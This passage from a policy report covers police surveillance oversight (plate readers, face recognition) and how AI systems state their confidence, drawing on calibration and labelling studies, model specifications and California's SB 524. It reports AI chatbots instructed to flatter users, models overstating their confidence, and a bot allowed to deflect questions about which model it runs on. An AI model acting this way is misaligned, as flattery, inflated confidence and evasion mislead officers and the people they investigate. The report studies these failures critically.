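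The board's advice did have some effect. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reports that the police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's dozens of recommendations, and OB Rag mentions new weekly audits that the police publish online. But agreeing to consider a recommendation doesn't commit the police to acting on it.

By November 2026, mostly the politics and the news had changed. One council member withdrew support in October. Two more followed after learning that the police had used plate readers in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer allegedly had an inappropriate relationship, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The police replied that their policy allowed them to use the readers to investigate specific allegations against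 officers. If so, the policy permitted something that several council members found unacceptable, and a more precise answer to "what may it be used for?" could have revealed this earlier.

The ordinance gave opponents a scheduled vote and several years of written criticism to cite, though it probably didn't cause the reversal on its own. It also let the council be selective, and at the same meeting members renewed approval for dozens of other police technologies.

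Other cities have also turned against plate readers. Santa Ana cancelled its contracts in November 2026 (Torres, 2026, *Santa Ana cancels license plate reader contracts*). Albany, California, rejected a replacement contract that would have reduced the number of cameras (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*). The council president in Columbus, Ohio, announced in December that the city would let its Flock contract expire, citing broken public trust after a year of misuse allegations (Focal News, 2026, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*).

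These decisions can't show that surveillance ordinances work, because a council can cancel a contract without one. Cancellations also make the news more often than renewals. To measure the ordinances' effect, researchers would have to compare similar cities with and without them, and count what each city approved, restricted and rejected. They should also count the products police never proposed because they expected a public fight. Deterring those proposals may be an ordinance's largest effect, but it leaves almost no record.

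### Rules against relying on a face match alone

DHS, ICE's parent department, adopted a directive on face recognition in September 2023. It barred agencies from using the technology "as the sole basis for law or civil enforcement related actions" and required human examiners to review potential matches before anyone acted on them, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. A 2021 ICE memo told the agency's investigators not to rely on any list of candidate matches for positive identification.

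The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Removes from Website Directive on Face Recognition and Face Capture Technologies* records that the directive was on the DHS website on 14 February 2025 and disappeared soon afterwards. The page is now labelled "archived content". Removing a rule from a website doesn't repeal it, and that November a coalition letter from EPIC (2025), a privacy group, still called the directive the most recent known DHS policy. But the uncertainty is itself harmful, because someone detained after a scan can't easily cite a rule that may no longer apply, and a supervisor can't be sure whether to enforce it. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE Launches New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* cites reporting by *Wired* that DHS approved Mobile Fortify after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition.

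Local rules of this kind often fail even when in force. Blueprint for Free Speech summarises a *Washington Post* review of 23 police departments, 15 of which had arrested people after face matches without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, officers were not supposed to treat a match as the only basis for a decision under official policy.

The phrase "sole basis" also leaves a gap. A detective can comply by adding a witness's choice from a photo lineup, as in the warrant application for Robert Dillon, even though a lookalike can fool both the software and the witness. A stronger rule would require evidence that doesn't depend on appearance and require the officer to tell the judge about the face search and any evidence against the match.

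### The police case for speed and secrecy

Police and their supporters argue that reviews delay tools that solve crimes. San Diego's mayor called plate readers a "critical crime fighting tool" in Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review*, and Axios reported that the cameras had assisted with hundreds of investigations. Some Oakland officials argued that the city needed the technology because it was short of officers. A resident called this a false choice in a written comment to the city.

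The argument about speed is strongest in an emergency, and San Diego's law already lets the police use a technology that the council hasn't approved when someone's life is in danger. In ordinary cases, the department can go to the council if the board hasn't acted within 90 days, so the board can't block a purchase by ignoring it. The years of delay in San Diego came largely from the backlog of existing equipment, which the police could keep using in the meantime. The paperwork is still a burden. The board pointed out that the city has no paid privacy specialists and leaves the reports to staff who may lack the training.

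Secrecy is a harder problem. David Nisleit, then San Diego's police chief, said that federal agencies forbid officers on joint task forces from disclosing their surveillance technology, and that a duty to report it would therefore force San Diego to leave those task forces. According to Cities Today, the council accepted this argument and exempted task-force work, despite objections from several groups. The exemption could matter more if ICE offers its face-scanning app to local police, because residents might have no right to learn that officers on a task force were using it.

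Most of what a community needs to know would not endanger an investigation. A suspect gains little from learning that 4% of alerts are wrong or that a dispatcher checks each one. Disclosing the locations of hidden cameras or the names on a watchlist could do harm, and San Diego's ordinance lets departments describe locations in general terms and leave out sensitive information. Where a detail has to stay secret, an independent auditor could inspect it and publish only the error rate and any broken rules. Residents would have to trust the auditor, but they would not have to rely on the police or the seller to evaluate themselves.

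## How an AI system can describe itself honestly

The error rate an auditor measured doesn't help an officer whose screen shows only "AI match: 97%". Face search software can't explain that number or warn the officer not to rely on it. The words on the screen are a statement by the seller or the agency that set up the software, and a court or city council can ask either to justify it.

Police can use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to search footage, summarise evidence or draft reports. An officer can also ask the model what it is and how sure it is. The developer's training and the seller's instructions influence the reply, but nobody checks it before the officer reads it. The reply's honesty therefore depends partly on how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

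### Is "this is AI" enough?

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a plain AI notice against stronger warnings. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. One group saw no banner above the chat, a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", a third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The table gives the change compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

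| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Perceived objectivity | Belief that one was in the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | No significant change | No significant change | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Warning about agreement | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Warning about agreement and harm | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (not significant) |

The AI notice had no significant effect on any measure, perhaps because most people who chat with a bot in a study already know it isn't a person. The warnings lowered trust but did not significantly change people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the conflict.

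Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not its influence on them. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because the significant drop of 0.11 in how objective people thought the chatbot was is barely larger than the non-significant drop of 0.09 in how right they felt. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their margins of error for the two warnings extend to about 0.20. The warnings may have slightly reduced the chatbot's influence without the study detecting it, but a large reduction is unlikely.

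Readers may not know whether a person or an AI wrote a text unless it has a label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had.

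The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed support by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) describes a British experiment in which 3,861 adults saw an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but it did not significantly change support for it.

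The two studies' results on accuracy may differ because the American label described the AI as an expert, while the British label revealed that ChatGPT had written what looked like the work of journalists. Both studies took place in mid-2024, and people's views of AI may have changed since then.

These studies tested labels on text, not on surveillance systems. Readers of a policy message can judge its argument whoever wrote it, but a face-match score comes with no argument, so an officer can judge it only by the two photographs and his or her beliefs about the software. A label could therefore matter more for a face match than for text, but none of these experiments tested that.

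### How accurately language models state their confidence

If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time.

Some errors were larger than that nine-point gap, in both directions. The models were underconfident on easy tests and overconfident on hard ones. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. When the guess had to be within a year, the models estimated a 34% chance of success, but the true chance was 10%. Identifying someone from a blurred camera image is also hard, so a model's confidence could be least reliable when an officer most wants to know it.

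Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches whether they are right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated each model's Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, while one given with 25% confidence adds about 0.06.

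The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the single human tester (0.105). Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, so a seller that uses a small model to save money may also be giving officers less reliable statements of confidence. (The Brier score also rewards being right more often, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration.)

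Even a very capable model can badly overestimate its chances of solving a problem. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematics problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's estimates for these averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

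Part of this overconfidence comes from the design, because a model that picks the problems it rates as most likely to be solved will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. The estimates still helped to rank the problems, since the model solved 4 of the 17 that it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. A police force could use such estimates to decide which leads to check first, but not to tell a judge how likely a lead is to be right.

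It is also unclear what a model's stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

Kumaran's measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. Four models' confidence ratings, given as verbal labels, scored between 53% and 65%. The probabilities the models calculated internally while choosing an answer scored between 62% and 80%, but many commercial products don't reveal them. An officer who asks "Are you sure?" may therefore learn mainly whether the model will keep the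 same answer.

None of these studies tested models on camera footage or police reports. A police force that wants to rely on a model's stated confidence would have to test it on its own material.

### How hedging affects users

A model's usual wording can also fail to convey uncertainty that the model could have expressed. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read explanations from three now-old models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and judged how likely the answers were to be right. On the same kind of measure that Kumaran used, the readers' judgments scored about 60%, while the models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%.

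Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to include expressions of certainty or doubt in their answers. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as saying it was 100% sure, it was wrong 15% of the time across five languages and 11% in English. Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. "The man in the red jacket enters at 9:14" may therefore be more persuasive than "The man in the red jacket definitely enters at 9:14", and leaving out a hedge can affect how much people rely on a statement.

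People rely less on an answer when the model hedges, but how much less depends on the wording. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...". Critics of humanlike language might prefer the second phrase, although the first seems to be the better warning.

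Villavicencio and colleagues showed 192 people a model's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words with high uncertainty.

Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. Scoring each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, perhaps because the scores gave the impression that somebody had already checked. Scoring whole answers or steps also lowered people's confidence in their own answers. No display reliably improved accuracy, though with about 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest improvement. A seller that adds a detailed confidence display to an evidence-summary tool could make officers check the evidence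 less.

### What developers and lawmakers require

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, calls for them to express neither more nor less confidence than the evidence supports. It counts "technically true statements" and "selective emphasis" as deception if they create a false impression. By that standard, "AI match: 97%" could be deceptive even if the software calculated the score correctly. Anthropic also condemns deliberately vague answers as "epistemic cowardice", so a model can't meet the standard by hedging everything.

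OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has similar rules in its Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) asks models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions" and counts it as lying to withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. If the details are long, the model should give the key points first and the rest on request.

Both companies let businesses that build products on their models limit what the models reveal. A business can give Claude another name and stop it from confirming that it is Claude, but Claude isn't allowed to deny being Claude, or to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. OpenAI goes further and lets explicit instructions override its rule against lying. In one example OpenAI approves of, a bot based on GPT-4 says it isn't sure whether it is based on GPT-4, because the developer asked it to deflect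 the question. A police-branded assistant may therefore not tell an officer which model it runs on, so the force should get that information from the seller in writing.

These documents describe goals that a model may not meet. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Disclosure laws mostly cover whether AI was involved, not how reliable it was. Gallegos and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated or manipulated content. The Act's 2024 text also requires developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it exempts many systems authorised by law for investigating crime. An officer would not learn from either disclosure how often a face search is wrong.

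California's SB 524 sets transparency requirements for police who use generative AI to write reports. The governor signed it on 10 October 2025 (Gov1, *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*). California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes software that turns an officer's body-camera audio into the first draft of a report, which the officer must then review and finish.

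Every page of a California police report written with AI must name the AI program and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence", according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). The officer must sign the report, and according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), an AI draft does not count as the officer's official statement. The police must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, according to a California Senate press release. In the release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, warns that police narratives too often become "the default truth".

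The notice can matter to a reader, as it may have for the Arizona judge in the drink-driving case. But the notice is the same whether the software wrote one paragraph or all of them, and if nearly every report carries it, judges may stop noticing it.

Keeping the first draft is more useful. EFF argues that the draft should let lawyers and judges see which parts the AI wrote and which the officer wrote. Suppose a report states that a man reached for his waistband. If the sentence is in the first draft but nobody on the recording mentions the movement, the software probably made it up. If the sentence appears only in the final version, the officer added it and can explain why. A notice alone would not help a defence lawyer work out which had happened.

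### Rewriting "AI match: 97%"

An officer can't tell from the words "AI match" how much to rely on the result, and the percentage looks like the chance that the software found the right man. The rewritten statement below uses invented figures for a search based on a frame from a shop's security camera.

| Part of the statement | Text on the officer's screen |
|---|---|
| What the software compared | "One frame from the shop's camera with 2 million booking photos. This photo had the highest score." |
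| What the number means | "97 is a similarity score out of 100. It is not the chance that both images show the same person." |
| Error rate in such images | "We tested frames of this quality. When the right person was in the database, their photo came first with a score of at least 97 in 60 of 100 searches. When the right person was not in the database, an innocent person's photo did so in 20 of 100." |
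| What the search cannot establish | "Whether the person on camera is in the database, or where the man in this photo was at the time." |
| Who must decide | "The investigating officer, who needs evidence that does not depend on appearance before seeking a warrant." |

The statement can't give the chance that the match is right, because that depends on how often the people police search for are in the database. Suppose half of them are, and nobody else scores 97 or higher when the right person is there. Out of 200 searches, 60 will put the right person first with a score of at least 97, and 20 will put an innocent person first with a score that high. Such a match is then right 75% of the time. If only one in five of the people sought is in the database, 100 searches will produce 12 right matches and 16 wrong ones with scores in the same range, so a match is right only 43% of the time.

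The third line, which gives the error rate, is the hardest to write because someone has to test the system on images like the ones police use, rather than on passport photographs. If nobody has run such a test, the line should be "Nobody has measured the error rate for images like this", which might persuade a police force to pay for one.

### "Is this him?"

Suppose an officer has a language model that can read the case file, including the face search result, and asks it, "Is this him?" A good answer would be: "I can't tell. The face search found a close resemblance, but when the right person isn't in the database, an innocent person scores this high in about one in five searches. I only read the score and didn't compare the faces myself. Nothing in the file places this man at the shop. His employer may have a record of his hours that day, and I'd check it before showing his photo to a witness."

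The answer begins with the doubt, in the first person, because the officer is most likely to notice it there. The only error rate it gives comes from a test of the face search. If the model added "I'm 85% confident", the officer might mistake that untested number for separate evidence. For the same reason, the model has to say whether it looked at the faces. If it compared them after reading the score, its opinion is not independent of the search.

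The model's answer should change with the evidence in the file. If jail records show that the man was in a cell at the time, the model should begin with "Almost certainly not" and cite the records. "I can't tell" would then be the kind of vague answer that Anthropic condemns in its document. If the man's fingerprints were on the till, the model should mention them, along with any innocent reason he might have had to touch it.

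### Unread detail and shifted blame

Officers may not read five lines of text. Many people in Kloft and colleagues' online experiment probably didn't take in the description of the AI, and the principal in the Maryland crisps case missed the text cancelling the alert. The screen could show only "Possible lead, not an identification" and the error rate, and officers could tap to see the rest. OpenAI recommends a similar approach for long explanations.

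But keeping a warning short may not be enough. The warnings in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment were a sentence or two long and stayed on screen throughout the chat, yet they had little or no influence on what people concluded. A more forceful design would require the officer to enter the other evidence against the suspect before the software released the match for use in a warrant application. An officer could still type something meaningless, but a supervisor or defence lawyer could later read it.

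A police force could test whether the rewritten statement helps by showing it to a random half of its officers and the old text to the rest, then comparing how many false matches and how many true matches each half rejects.

Modest wording can also protect the seller by shifting blame to the officer. After Angela Lipps's arrest, the maker of the face search software replied that officers must corroborate a match, and a line saying that the officer is responsible for the decision would support the same defence. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" carries no risk for the seller, because it remains true whatever mistakes the system makes. A language model that ends every answer with "please verify" has the same fault, and officers can't tell from the warning which answers most need checking.

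A seller that states a specific error rate will find it harder to avoid blame. If it states that an innocent person scores 97 or more in 20 of 100 searches and an auditor finds 40, it is responsible for a false claim. The statement of the error rate should therefore name who ran the test and who chose the threshold, and the police force should keep a copy of what the officer saw, as California requires for first drafts of AI-written police reports. A court could then judge whether the officer ignored a clear warning or relied on a misleading one.

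Some results are so unreliable that no wording can make them safe to use. If tests show that searches using very blurred frames usually rank an innocent person first, the seller can block those searches instead of warning about them, so that the officer never has to decide whether to believe the result.
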